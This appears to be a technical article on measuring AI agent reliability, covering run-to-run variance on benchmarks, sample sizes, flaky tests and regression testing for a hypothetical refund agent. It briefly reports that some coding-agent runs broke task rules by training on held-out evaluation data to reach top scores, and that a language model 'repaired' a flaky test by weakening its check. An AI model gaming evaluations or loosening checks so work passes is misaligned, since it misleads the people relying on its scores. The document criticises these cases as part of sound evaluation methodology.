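A benchmark with hundreds of tasks averages out some of this variation, and researchers often run each task just once. In February 2026, Bjarnason and colleagues published a test of how reliable these single-run scores are. They ran three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using each model in two scaffolds, at both temperature 0 and the temperature its developers recommend. They ran each of these 12 configurations ten times, which produced 60,000 trajectories.

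The highest and lowest scores for the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, DeepSWE-preview in a simple scaffold averaged 31.4%, but its ten scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. Someone who ran the benchmark once could have reported any of them. The flaws in SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests do not explain this spread, because every run used the same tests.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not stop scores from varying between runs. Qwen3-32B's scores in the R2E-Gym scaffold still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. In the simpler scaffold, the standard deviation of its scores (a measure of their typical distance from the average) rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. The lower temperature also reduced DeepSWE-preview's average in the simpler scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%, while Devstral-2's hardly changed. If the shop tests its agent at temperature 0 but uses another setting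 with customers, the test results may not reflect how the agent performs for them.

A trivial difference between runs can decide whether an agent solves a task. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the agent had to add a method to Paginator, a class that divides a long list into pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent then searched a single file and inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax. In the second, it searched the whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task.

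Bjarnason and colleagues also used the ten runs to measure consistency. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of the tasks in a single attempt (pass@1), 52.9% in at least one of five attempts (pass@5), and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). Devstral-2, in the simple scaffold, had a pass@1 of 63.5% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, so its success rate fell by a much smaller proportion when all five attempts had to succeed.

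### Detecting a difference between two agents

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many times one would have to run the whole benchmark to detect an improvement. Let Δ be the true difference between two agents' average scores and σ the standard deviation of a score from run to run. The number of runs for each agent is

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The median standard deviation in their experiment was 1.5 points. To detect a 2-point gain, n must be at least 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 2)² = 8.8, so each agent needs about nine runs. Detecting a 1-point gain takes 36 runs per agent, because halving the difference quadruples the required number of runs. The table shows the result for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations they observed.

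| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

These numbers are for a benchmark of 500 tasks, and a smaller set produces noisier scores. If the refund agent passes each of its 50 scenarios 90% of the time, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or 4.2 points. The shop would need to run the full set about 12 times per version to detect a 5-point difference and about 71 times to detect a 2-point difference. With a sequential test, the shop analyzes results as they arrive and can sometimes stop earlier.

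The variation is even more noticeable when a team has only one task. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) tested coding agents by asking them to improve a working program that predicts which flights will leave late. The score was the probability that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The study ran each of six combinations of scaffold and model 52 times. The standard deviation between identical runs was typically 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst combinations differed by only 0.0095.

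They then simulated comparisons based on three runs of each option. When two scaffolds used the same model, the one with the lower average came out ahead in 28–44% of the possible comparisons. Distinguishing the scaffolds reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. Even a larger model that was clearly better on average lost to a smaller model from the same family 28% of the time when each ran once. These figures come from a single task and would be smaller for an average over many tasks, but a company that tries two agents on its own favourite problem is also relying on a single task.

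A few runs still helped produce a better program. Keeping the best of three attempts raised the typical score by 0.0081, nearly as much as the 0.0091 gained by switching to the larger model. But ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules, for instance by training on data reserved for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore rejected those runs before choosing the best of the rest.

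### Adding runs or adding scenarios

The power calculation treats the set of tasks as fixed. It can show that one agent is better than another on these 500 tasks, but customers will ask for other things. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty. If the shop tests M scenarios with N runs each, the variance of the average success rate is

τ² / M + w / (N × M)

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rates across scenarios, and w is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the success rate in one scenario. Adding scenarios reduces both terms, while adding runs per scenario reduces only the term with w.

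After one run of each of the 50 scenarios, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 5.7 points for both Agent A and Agent B. With ten runs of each scenario, Agent A's standard error falls to 1.8 points, but Agent B's stays at 5.7 because repeating its scenarios always gives the same results. To learn more about how Agent B will treat customers, the shop has to write new scenarios.

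People who count repeated attempts at the same task as separate tasks can be far too confident in their results. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks gave 2.5. They assume that the tasks are a random sample of what the agent will face, and warn that extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative selection.

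A selection of tests can mislead if the tasks are too short. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, now fairly old, on 396 tasks. The average success rate in a single run was 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes and 52% on tasks that take at least two hours. Success rates fell steeply for programming but hardly changed for document processing. If the shop tests only short requests about one pair of shoes, it may overestimate how well the agent will handle a customer with three orders and a partial return.

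Small test sets are a particular problem for pass^k. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) describes tests on 119 positions in Chinese chess, with three attempts at each. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a pass^3 of 5.9%. In about half of random ten-position subsets, pass^3 was zero. The researchers also caution against using three attempts to predict success over more attempts.

The shop might save money by running only part of its set, but no fixed percentage is safe for every set. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed old benchmark results to see how many tasks were needed to reach the same conclusion about which of two agents is better, with few errors and at most a quarter of the comparisons left undecided. AppWorld, which tests agents that operate apps, needed 15% of its tasks, τ-bench 25% and SWE-bench Verified 90%. The shop would therefore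 have to repeat this analysis on its own past results before dropping any scenarios.

### Ruling out rare failures

An average says little about mistakes that are rare but costly, such as sending a refund to a stranger. Suppose the agent makes this mistake in a share q of its runs. The probability of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − q)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

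(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

q ≈ 3 / n

If the agent completes 300 runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this estimate the rule of three. A shop whose agent handles 2,000 similar requests a month could therefore face up to about 20 failures a month. If one of the 300 runs fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1.6%.

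The rule of three is slightly too pessimistic for small numbers of runs, where it is better to solve the equation exactly. Peng and colleagues did this for 20 correct decisions out of 20 and found that the result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%. The rule of three would have given 85%.

The limit applies only to the kinds of request the shop has tested. If it spreads 300 clean runs evenly over 50 scenarios, the 1% limit holds for the average failure rate across them. Each scenario gets only six runs, and six clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% in that scenario. More runs of the same 50 scenarios would not reveal an error that none of them can trigger. If an error has a one in a thousand chance of occurring in any conversation, 300 runs would have a 26% chance of revealing it, and about 3,000 would be needed for a 95% chance.

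The pass criterion also has to detect failures reliably. If the checker wrongly passes 30% of bad runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.4% even after 300 runs with no recorded failures.

### Choosing k and n for the refund agent

The shop could reasonably start with ten runs of each scenario, or 500 in total, with k set to 5. Pass^5 is then the chance that five customers in a row with the same request all get the right result. If the agent truly passes every scenario 90% of the time, ten runs of each would measure pass@1 to within about 3 points and pass^5 to within about 9. With only five runs of each, the margins would be about 4 and 14 points, and each scenario would count toward pass^5 as either a complete success or a complete failure. These margins apply only to the agent's performance on the 50 scenarios.

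The shop can then choose a few scenarios in which a mistake would be expensive and run them many more times. To find how many runs each scenario needs, it should decide what failure rate it could tolerate and divide 3 by that rate. A limit of 1% requires 300 runs without a failure, and a limit of 0.1% requires 3,000. If the shop cannot do that many runs, it can restrict the tool, for example by making the payment system reject any refund without a completed identity check.

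The cost of 500 runs depends heavily on the agent. Khanal and colleagues paid about half a cent per run for their open-weight models, so 500 runs would cost about $2.50. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated that, with the same model, one of their much longer programming jobs cost $0.08 per run in one scaffold and $1.86 in another. At those prices, 500 runs would cost $40 or $930.

Having people repeat the tests would be much more expensive. At the pace Vaghasiya and colleagues measured, experts would need 90 hours to review 500 runs. If every report came from one run, a crowdtest of the average size in Wang and colleagues' data would cover each of the 50 scenarios only about four times. It makes more sense for the shop to automate the repeats and ask its testers to look for requests that the 50 scenarios leave out.

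## Telling an unreliable agent from an unreliable test

After running each scenario ten times, the shop will find some that passed seven times and failed three. The agent may have made a mistake in those three runs, or the checker or test database may have malfunctioned. When an ordinary test is flaky, software teams usually suspect the test before the product. But an agent is itself a likely cause of inconsistent results, so the shop needs a way to tell agent failures from test failures.

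### How software teams handle flaky tests

To find flaky tests, a team runs each test repeatedly on the same code and looks for mixed results. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (Berndt, Bach and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30 runs of the existing tests of two database systems exposed 13 flaky tests among 19,947 in SAP HANA (0.07%) and 13 among 2,127 in MySQL (0.61%). Such counts miss rare failures. Thirty runs have a 99% chance of exposing a test that fails 15% of the time, but only a 26% chance if it fails 1% of the time.

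Even a low rate of flaky results causes trouble in a large set of tests. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reports that about 1.5% of Google's test runs gave a flaky result. An average project had around 1,000 tests, so about 15 would fail for no good reason each time. About 84% of changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. Google later found that larger tests were more likely to be flaky. This is a bad sign for agent tests, because each one involves a model, a database and several tools.

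*Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) examined builds (automated runs that compile and test a change) from 1,960 Java projects. Developers reran 52,610 builds, not counting those that had only been waiting for approval, and 68% of these gave a different result with no change to the code. Of the builds whose result changed, 29% needed more than one rerun.

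The fault usually lies in the test or its surroundings. In *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System*, Berndt, Bach and Baltes (2026) used language models to classify 559 reports of flaky tests that SAP HANA's developers had fixed. The most common causes were concurrency (23%), where parallel operations finish in an unexpected order, and timeouts (16%). Another 10% came from overly strict checks, such as expecting rows in a fixed order when the database may return them in any order. Only 6% came from defects in the database software. The models' labels agreed only moderately well with human ones (κ = 0.63), so these shares are approximate.

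Teams respond to flaky tests by rerunning, quarantining or repairing them. Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, reruns a failed test up to five times and lets the build continue if one run passes, as Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*. At Google, developers could mark a test as flaky so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. Google also had a tool that quarantined very flaky tests by stopping them from blocking a release, and asked developers to fix them.

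Repair is harder. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Uber that runs a flaky test up to 1,000 times to reproduce the failure, then prompts a language model for a fix. It repaired 47.6% of the tests whose failures it could reproduce, and developers accepted 51.8% of the fixes. A fix can also make a test useless. In one example, a test failed when an expected function call came too late. A language model given only the test code made the call optional, which stopped the failures but would have hidden a missing call. The shop would make the same mistake if it loosened a pass criterion until an unstable scenario always passed.

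### Why rerunning until a pass misleads

Facebook's *Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020) explains that engineers rerun failed tests because they trust a pass, while "a failure is merely a hint to run the test again". This makes sense if the program always does the same thing, because a single pass shows that the code works and the failure must have come from something else. An agent may act differently on each run, so a single pass shows only that it can succeed.

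If the shop reruns a failed scenario and accepts any pass, it is measuring pass@k. For an agent that succeeds with probability p in each run, this equals

1 − (1 − p)^k

The table shows how often a scenario would appear as a pass. Six tries match Chromium's rule of one run plus up to five reruns.

| True success rate | One try | Up to three tries | Up to six tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
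| 60% | 60% | 93.6% | 99.6% |
| 30% | 30% | 65.7% | 88.2% |

Suppose a change to the instructions reduces the agent's success rate on late returns from 90% to 60%. With three tries, the scenario still passes 94% of the time, so the shop probably won't notice the drop. If 2,000 customers a month request late returns, the number who get the wrong result rises from 200 to 800.

The opposite policy, requiring every scenario to pass on its only run, creates false alarms. If the agent passes each of the 50 scenarios 98% of the time, all 50 pass in only 36% of suite runs (0.98^50). The shop would block almost two releases in three even if the agent had not become worse. For all 50 to pass in 95% of suite runs, the agent would need to pass each scenario about 99.9% of the time.

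Allowing three tries per scenario would remove nearly all these false alarms, but it would also hide the fall from 90% to 60%. It is better to fix the number of runs in advance, complete them all whatever the early results, and record how many passed. The shop can then set a minimum pass rate for each scenario based on how much a failure would cost.

### Finding the source of the variation

A success rate describes the agent only if the test is reliable. The shop can check this by holding more and more of the test fixed.

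| What the shop does | What can still change the result |
|---|---|
| Scores one saved trajectory many times | The checker |
| Resets the database and repeats the whole run | The agent, the live tools, the customer's replies and the checker |
| Repeats the run with recorded tool results and fixed customer messages | The agent and the checker |

The shop should first separate failures from runs that never finished. In *ARIA* (2026), a language model tests car infotainment systems by operating them. When researchers ran six scenarios five times each, most of the variation came from runs that ended in an error, such as reaching a step limit, rather than from conflicting verdicts, and a simple pass/fail record would have hidden this.

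The shop takes one saved trajectory, including the final state of the database, and **scores it ten times**. A coded check should give the same verdict every time. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) did this with the coded graders of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. For each of the 108 tasks, five repeats on the same output gave identical verdicts.

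An LLM judge may vary more. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, reports that when a judge scored the same trajectories three times, Kimi 2.6's success rate had a standard deviation of 0.79 points. Across three complete reruns of the agent, the standard deviation was 0.70 points. Three repeats are too few for a precise comparison, but the judge alone may account for much of the variation in that benchmark's scores. The variation was small in both cases and did not change the models' ranking.

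A checker can also be consistently wrong, so the shop should test it on trajectories whose correct verdict is already known. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, tested this kind of audit by adding defects to three evaluation systems. The audit caught 56 of 63 combinations of defect and system, but it never detected a checker that was too lenient about numbers. The shop should therefore include a trajectory in which the agent refunds $81 instead of $80.

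**Resetting the environment before each repeat** keeps one run from affecting the next. All 13 flaky MySQL tests failed because their first run left something behind that broke later runs. Similarly, a refund agent that finds a refund left over from the previous run may correctly refuse to issue another, and the checker will fail it.

Leftover data can also make a bad agent look reliable, as Chen found while using τ-bench. The benchmark's scoring function records the agent's final database state, then resets the database and runs the reference solution to work out the correct final state. This doesn't affect the first score, but it leaves the reference solution's result in the database. Chen's software scored each run a second time after the conversation had ended, and so compared that result with itself.

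Of 4,320 runs, 4,194 passed this faulty database check. Chen then replayed the agents' recorded tool calls on a clean database, and only 2,883 passed. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents' success rates fell by 24 to 34 percentage points, and a different agent ranked first. Repeating the runs would not have revealed the problem, because nearly all of them would have passed again. The shop can check for such faults by comparing the database before and after scoring, and by running the scenarios in a different order.

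Repeating a few scenarios on a second, separately configured system also helps. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 649 projects in OpenStack, a family of cloud-computing software, and found 1,105 tests that were flaky in some projects but stable in others, mainly because of timing problems, inconsistent build settings and mismatched software versions.

If the results still vary, the shop can replace the live tools with recordings of their results. The agent then receives the same saved answer every time it looks up the order, so a delayed parcel or a slow payment system cannot affect the run. If the agent makes a call that was not recorded, such as looking up the customer before the order, the test needs either a recorded answer for that call or a working copy of the database.

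Some tools are difficult to replay faithfully. Chen cites reports of tools whose answers depend on the time, and of tools that save a change and then return an error. If a refund tool sends the money and then times out, a replay that assumes the refund failed will produce the wrong account balance. Huo and colleagues add that current testing frameworks provide only limited support for replaying or logging the parts of a run that vary.

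Once the checker is consistent and the database, tool results and customer messages are fixed, any remaining variation comes from the agent, meaning the model, the servers that run it or the scaffold. Reading the trajectories can show which. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for coding agents in which Kimi K2.6 came last with 28 points out of 100. Twenty of 21 reviews mentioned tool calls with incorrectly formatted arguments. Podivilov and colleagues traced the problem to software at OpenRouter, the service through which they accessed the model. In another case, a timing error in their own scaffold crashed a run when the agent called several tools at once.

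Neither problem is strong evidence about the model's abilities, but both would affect anyone using the same setup. If the shop's live agent uses the same provider and scaffold as the test, these failures should count against its success rate. The shop can use the diagnosis to work out whom to ask for a fix.

### Separating hard scenarios from inconsistent behaviour

Agents A and B had the same average success rate, but A failed because it was inconsistent and B because ten scenarios were too hard for it. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, separate these two causes with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a measure that psychologists and medical researchers use to assess the reliability of measurements:

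ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between scenarios and σ_w² is the average variance between runs of the same scenario. Milletarì and Kundu call these τ² and w. Agent A has an ICC of 0, because all its variation occurs between runs, and Agent B has an ICC of 1.

Suppose the refund agent always passes 30 of the 50 scenarios, passes 15 half the time and always fails five. Its average success rate is 75%. The variance between scenarios is 0.1125, and the average variance between runs is 15 × 0.25 / 50, or 0.075. The ICC is 0.1125 / 0.1875 = 0.6, so scenario difficulty accounts for 60% of the variation and inconsistency between runs for 40%.

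With only a few runs per scenario, the shop will overestimate the ICC unless it corrects for chance. If it runs each scenario T times, chance adds σ_w² / T to the variance of the observed success rates, and the shop should subtract this when it estimates σ_b². Mustahsan and colleagues used the uncorrected variance, and their estimates fell as they added runs. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and web search, the estimate was 0.43 with two runs per question and 0.30 with 64. They found that estimates stabilized after 8 to 16 runs on easier questions and about 32 on the hardest.

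The ICC is easy to misread as a consistency score. Mustahsan and colleagues describe values of 0.75 or more as good and values below 0.5 as poor. But an agent that passes each scenario 98% of the time has an ICC of 0, because no scenario is harder than another. Their results on the hardest GAIA questions show a similar problem. The variance between runs in this table follows from their published figures.

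| Model | Success rate | Variance between questions | Variance between runs | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.094 | 0.63 |

GPT-5's results varied about twice as much from run to run as GPT-4o's, although Mustahsan and colleagues interpret GPT-5's higher ICC as better consistency. GPT-4o varied less because it almost always failed. The shop should therefore report the success rate and σ_w² alongside the ICC, as Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend.

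σ_w² also includes noise from the test. Mustahsan and colleagues used an LLM judge without checking whether it gave consistent verdicts, and they counted any run that took more than 120 seconds as a failure. The shop can estimate the judge's share of the variance by having it score each saved trajectory several times. If the judge passes a trajectory with probability q, it adds q(1 − q) to the variance for that run. If this averages 0.02 and σ_w² is 0.075, the agent and its environment account for the remaining 0.055.

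### How unstable agents are in practice

Podivilov and colleagues ran the same AgentLens configuration five times, using the model GLM-5.1. The benchmark has 16 coding scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user, for 32 test points. The agent passed the formal checks in all five runs on 15 points, never on one, and in some runs but not others on the remaining 16.

The overall quality score hardly showed this, averaging 67.3 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94 points. The formal checks accounted for 60.5% of its variance, and the LLM judges' scores for the rest. Podivilov and colleagues conclude that the agent sometimes finished a task and sometimes did not. That is plausible, since most of the formal checks are simple rules or software tests, but the simulated users could also have behaved differently from run to run.

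A retry policy would hide much of the agent's inconsistency. The agent passed 72.5% of single runs. Allowing up to five tries would have produced a pass on 31 of the 32 points, although only 15 passed all five runs. After the correction for five runs, the ICC is about 0.37, so inconsistency between runs accounts for more of the variation than task difficulty does.

Sediqin and colleagues found a different pattern when they ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs, giving a ratio of 0.78, which would count as good on the scale above. The ratio was high largely because the agent never passed 63 of the tasks. It passed the other 24 at least once, but only 12 of them every time. Those 24 tasks would matter most to someone choosing work to give this agent.

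This study gives better evidence about the agent than AgentLens does, because the researchers tested the graders for consistency and removed runs that failed for technical reasons. Signs of technical failure included exhausted credit, a crashed test environment and no tool calls. The shop should be careful with the last sign, since an agent that refuses a refund without looking up the order also makes no tool calls.

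Five runs are still too few to label a task reliably. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five and looking stable. When Sediqin and colleagues repeated 50 of the 87 tasks in a separate set of runs, the score moved between fail, partial and pass on 46% of them, compared with 25% in the full set. They treat this as a sign that the stability verdict is itself a sample. The gap is large for chance alone, so the choice of tasks or a change in conditions may also have contributed.

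Rerunning only the failures would miss many of these cases, because an unreliable agent can pass on its first run. Sediqin and colleagues examined 180 instances in which one of five agents passed a Terminal-Bench task on the first of five runs. In 68 of them, the agent failed at least one later run.

### When to keep an unstable scenario

The shop should keep an unstable scenario if customers could experience the same variation. Suppose the agent refunds the 40-day-old shoes in three of ten runs and the trajectories confirm the mistake. The scenario is working properly, and the shop should report a 70% success rate. Quarantining the scenario would remove a known fault from the results. Quarantining every scenario with mixed results would have removed half the test points in AgentLens.

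Discarding unstable tests can hide real faults even in ordinary software. Haben and colleagues studied 10,000 Chromium builds and found that tests that were flaky at some point revealed more than a third of all regression faults. The existing methods they tried for predicting which tests are flaky were 99.2% precise, but a team that ignored every failure those methods flagged would have missed about 76% of the faults. Micco also warned that quarantining a test could hide a real bug.

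Quarantine is appropriate when the test is at fault, for example when a judge changes its verdict on the same trajectory, a database keeps refunds from earlier runs, or a policy clause supports two different answers. The shop should leave the scenario out of the success rate until somebody repairs it, but keep running it and saving the trajectories. It should also publish the number of quarantined scenarios, because removing difficult ones could raise the success rate even if the agent hadn't improved.

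Timeouts can come from a faulty test environment or from conditions that customers also face. If the payment system is slow only in the test environment, the shop should fix the environment and repeat the run. If it is also slow for customers, the shop should keep the scenario, because the agent has to handle the delay without paying twice or falsely announcing a refund.

Facebook's method for finding the background failure rate could help when the variation is small. It compares each test with the simplest possible test in the same framework. The simplest tests failed well under 1% of the time for small pieces of code, but up to 10% of the time in some frameworks that test a whole product. The shop could add a scenario in which a customer only asks for an order's status, and run it several hundred times. If 2% of those runs fail, the shop should read the failed trajectories before blaming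 the agent for a 2% failure rate in other scenarios.

If one run in 300 sends a refund to a stranger, the shop has found a real fault, even if the next 20 runs pass.

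## Checking whether a new version is worse

When someone at the shop edits the refund instructions or switches to a cheaper model, the shop needs to know whether the agent has become worse. Running each regression test once isn't enough to tell, because the shop has to compare the success rates of the old and new versions, and it has only estimates of both.

### What can change between versions

The shop itself can change the model, the instructions, the tools or the scaffold. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding agent worse in the spring of 2026. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Later that month, it changed the scaffold to clear old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug caused the scaffold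 to keep clearing it on every turn, so the agent lost track of why it had taken its earlier steps. In April, Anthropic added an instruction limiting most final answers to 100 words, and the agent's coding got worse.

The model's provider can also change something without the knowledge of the company running the agent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses. If a company's agent ran on Claude, its success rate could have fallen even though the company had changed nothing.

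*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of regression tests and running it automatically whenever the provider, model version, prompts, or method of ranking retrieved documents changes, or the documents themselves get a major update. The refund shop should also run the set when its tools or scaffold change, and on a schedule, perhaps weekly, to catch unannounced updates.

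Checking a new version's replies for differences from the old version's saved replies would flag almost every run, because equally good replies can be worded differently, such as "I have refunded $80 to your card" and "Your $80 refund is on its way." Even the verdicts can change when the agent hasn't. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, put the same 25,282 benchmark questions to a small Llama model twice, using the same command. The verdict changed on 1.3% of the questions, but accuracy moved by only 0.02 percentage points because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

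### A drop larger than a stated margin

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a report on a software library for testing agents, proposes a definition that allows for this variation. A new version has regressed if

p_new < p_old − δ

where p_old and p_new are the true success rates and δ is the smallest drop that matters. The shop has to choose δ. A drop from 90% to 80% would double the number of customers who get the wrong result, which the shop may well consider too much.

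The shop can't observe the true rates, so Bhardwaj uses three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. The third is easiest to see with a single version and a fixed standard. Suppose the agent must succeed at least 85% of the time, and it succeeds in 45 of 50 runs. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the true rate could be above or below 85% and the verdict is inconclusive. At the same 90% success rate, the verdict is still inconclusive after 100 runs. After 200, the interval starts just above 85% and the agent passes.

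To compare two versions, the shop calculates how often chance alone would produce a drop as large as the one it observed. If that is less than 5% of the time, the drop is statistically significant and the new version fails. If the drop is not significant, the new version passes only if the shop did enough runs to have a good chance of detecting a drop of δ. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. In Bhardwaj's design, a pass allows the release, a fail blocks it, and an inconclusive result goes to a person.

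### How many runs the comparison needs

Suppose one scenario has a success rate of 90%, and the shop wants to detect a fall to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of detecting the fall (90% power). The test is one-sided because the shop is only looking for a drop.

If the shop already knows the old rate, it needs to run only the new version. The number of runs is

n = (1.645 × √(p_old(1 − p_old)) + 1.28 × √(p_new(1 − p_new)))² / δ²

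The 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate and the 1.28 sets the power. With these numbers, n = (1.645 × 0.3 + 1.28 × 0.4)² / 0.1², or about 100.

Usually the shop has to estimate the old rate as well. Both estimates then contain chance error, and the number of runs for each version becomes

n = (1.645 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 1.28 × √(p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)))² / δ²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates, here 0.85. This gives 217 runs of the old version and 217 of the new one. The table shows how quickly the numbers grow as the margin shrinks.

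| Fall to detect | Runs of the new version if the old rate is known | Runs of each version if both rates are estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 30 | 67 |
| 90% to 80% | 102 | 217 |
| 90% to 85% | 362 | 748 |

Bhardwaj says about 100 runs per scenario are needed to detect a 10-point drop, but that is enough only if the old version's rate is known. With 100 runs of each version, the shop would detect the fall from 90% to 80% about 63% of the time.

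If the shop has thousands of recent runs of the old version, it can treat the old version's rate as known. It can also reuse a smaller set of saved runs, which halves the number of new runs needed for each comparison. But if the provider has updated the model since the saved runs, the shop may blame its own new instructions for the effects of that update. Alternating runs of the old and new versions on the same day avoids this.

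Under Bhardwaj's rule, a version must also show an observed drop of at least δ to fail. This condition is meant to keep trivial drops from blocking a release, but it also hides real ones. If δ is 10 points and the true drop is exactly 10, the observed drop will be smaller than 10 about half the time, so the rule will fail only about half of such versions, however many runs the shop adds. Bhardwaj gives a proof that the power is 90%, which is impossible when one of the two conditions for failing a version is met only about half the time.

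The shop should leave this condition out. Without it, an observed drop of about 5.6 points is enough for a fail with 217 runs of each version. The shop will also block some versions whose true drop is smaller, including nearly half of those that are 5 points worse.

### Stopping early with Wald's sequential test

If a new version fails its first five runs, the shop probably does not need to run the other 95. But it cannot apply the ordinary test after every run and stop at the first significant result, because each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that accounts for repeated checks. Here, it would keep a running score of how well a 90% success rate explains the results compared with an 80% rate.

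The score starts at 0. Each pass adds ln(0.8 / 0.9), or −0.118, because a pass is slightly more likely at 90%. Each failure adds ln(0.2 / 0.1), or 0.693, because a failure is twice as likely at 80%. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power, the test has two stopping points:

- The version passes when the score falls to ln(0.10 / 0.95), or −2.25.
- The version fails when the score rises to ln(0.90 / 0.05), or 2.89.

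Clearing a version with no failures takes twenty passes, which bring the score to −2.36. Five straight failures bring it to 3.47, which is enough to reject the version. Most versions get a mix of passes and failures, and each failure cancels out about six passes.

The test takes about 54 runs on average if the true rate is 90% or 80%. Bhardwaj's worked example gives 34 runs for a version that has fallen to 80%, but the formula in the same report gives about 54. The test is slowest when the true rate is around 85%, averaging about 80 runs. Individual tests can take much longer than these averages.

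The shop will probably set a limit on the number of runs and call the result inconclusive if the test reaches it. Bhardwaj suggests a limit of 30 for drops of 15 points or more. That limit would be too low for a 10-point margin, because a version with a true success rate of 90% would pass within 30 runs only about 27% of the time.

Wald's test as described here also assumes that the old version's success rate is known. If the shop thinks the old version succeeds 90% of the time but the true figure is 85%, an equally good new version will often fail the test.

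### Testing 50 scenarios at once

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test. If the shop tests each of its 50 scenarios separately and nothing has changed, it will get 2.5 false alarms on average (50 × 0.05). A rule that blocks the release whenever any scenario fails would therefore block 92% of harmless updates (1 − 0.95^50).

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, here 50, so a scenario fails only if its p-value is below 0.001. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a drop at least as large as the observed one. Bhardwaj uses Holm's method, which is slightly less strict. The shop sorts the 50 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/50, the second with 0.05/49, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. If the three smallest are 0.0004, 0.0009 and 0.004, the first two scenarios fail and the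 third does not, because 0.004 is larger than 0.05/48. Both methods keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%.

With the correction, the shop needs 485 runs of each version per scenario, instead of 217, to keep 90% power at the 0.001 level. That comes to 24,250 runs of each version in total.

A cheaper approach is to test every scenario at the 5% level, then retest the ones that fail using only new runs. An unchanged scenario has a 1 in 400 chance of failing both tests, so 50 of them would produce an average of 0.125 false alarms. Power also falls, because a real 10-point drop has to be detected twice, which happens 81% of the time.

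The shop could also make fewer comparisons. It could compare only the overall success rates, but if one of the 50 scenarios fell from 90% to zero, the average would drop by just 1.8 points. *CASPER* (2026) supports a compromise from earlier research, which is to look for regressions in groups of related cases. The shop might have five groups of ten scenarios, with one group for late returns and another for identity checks. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in a group's average takes about 330 runs of each version, or 33 per scenario, even after correcting for five tests. The groups have to be chosen carefully, because the group's average can still hide a drop in one scenario if the other nine don't drop too.

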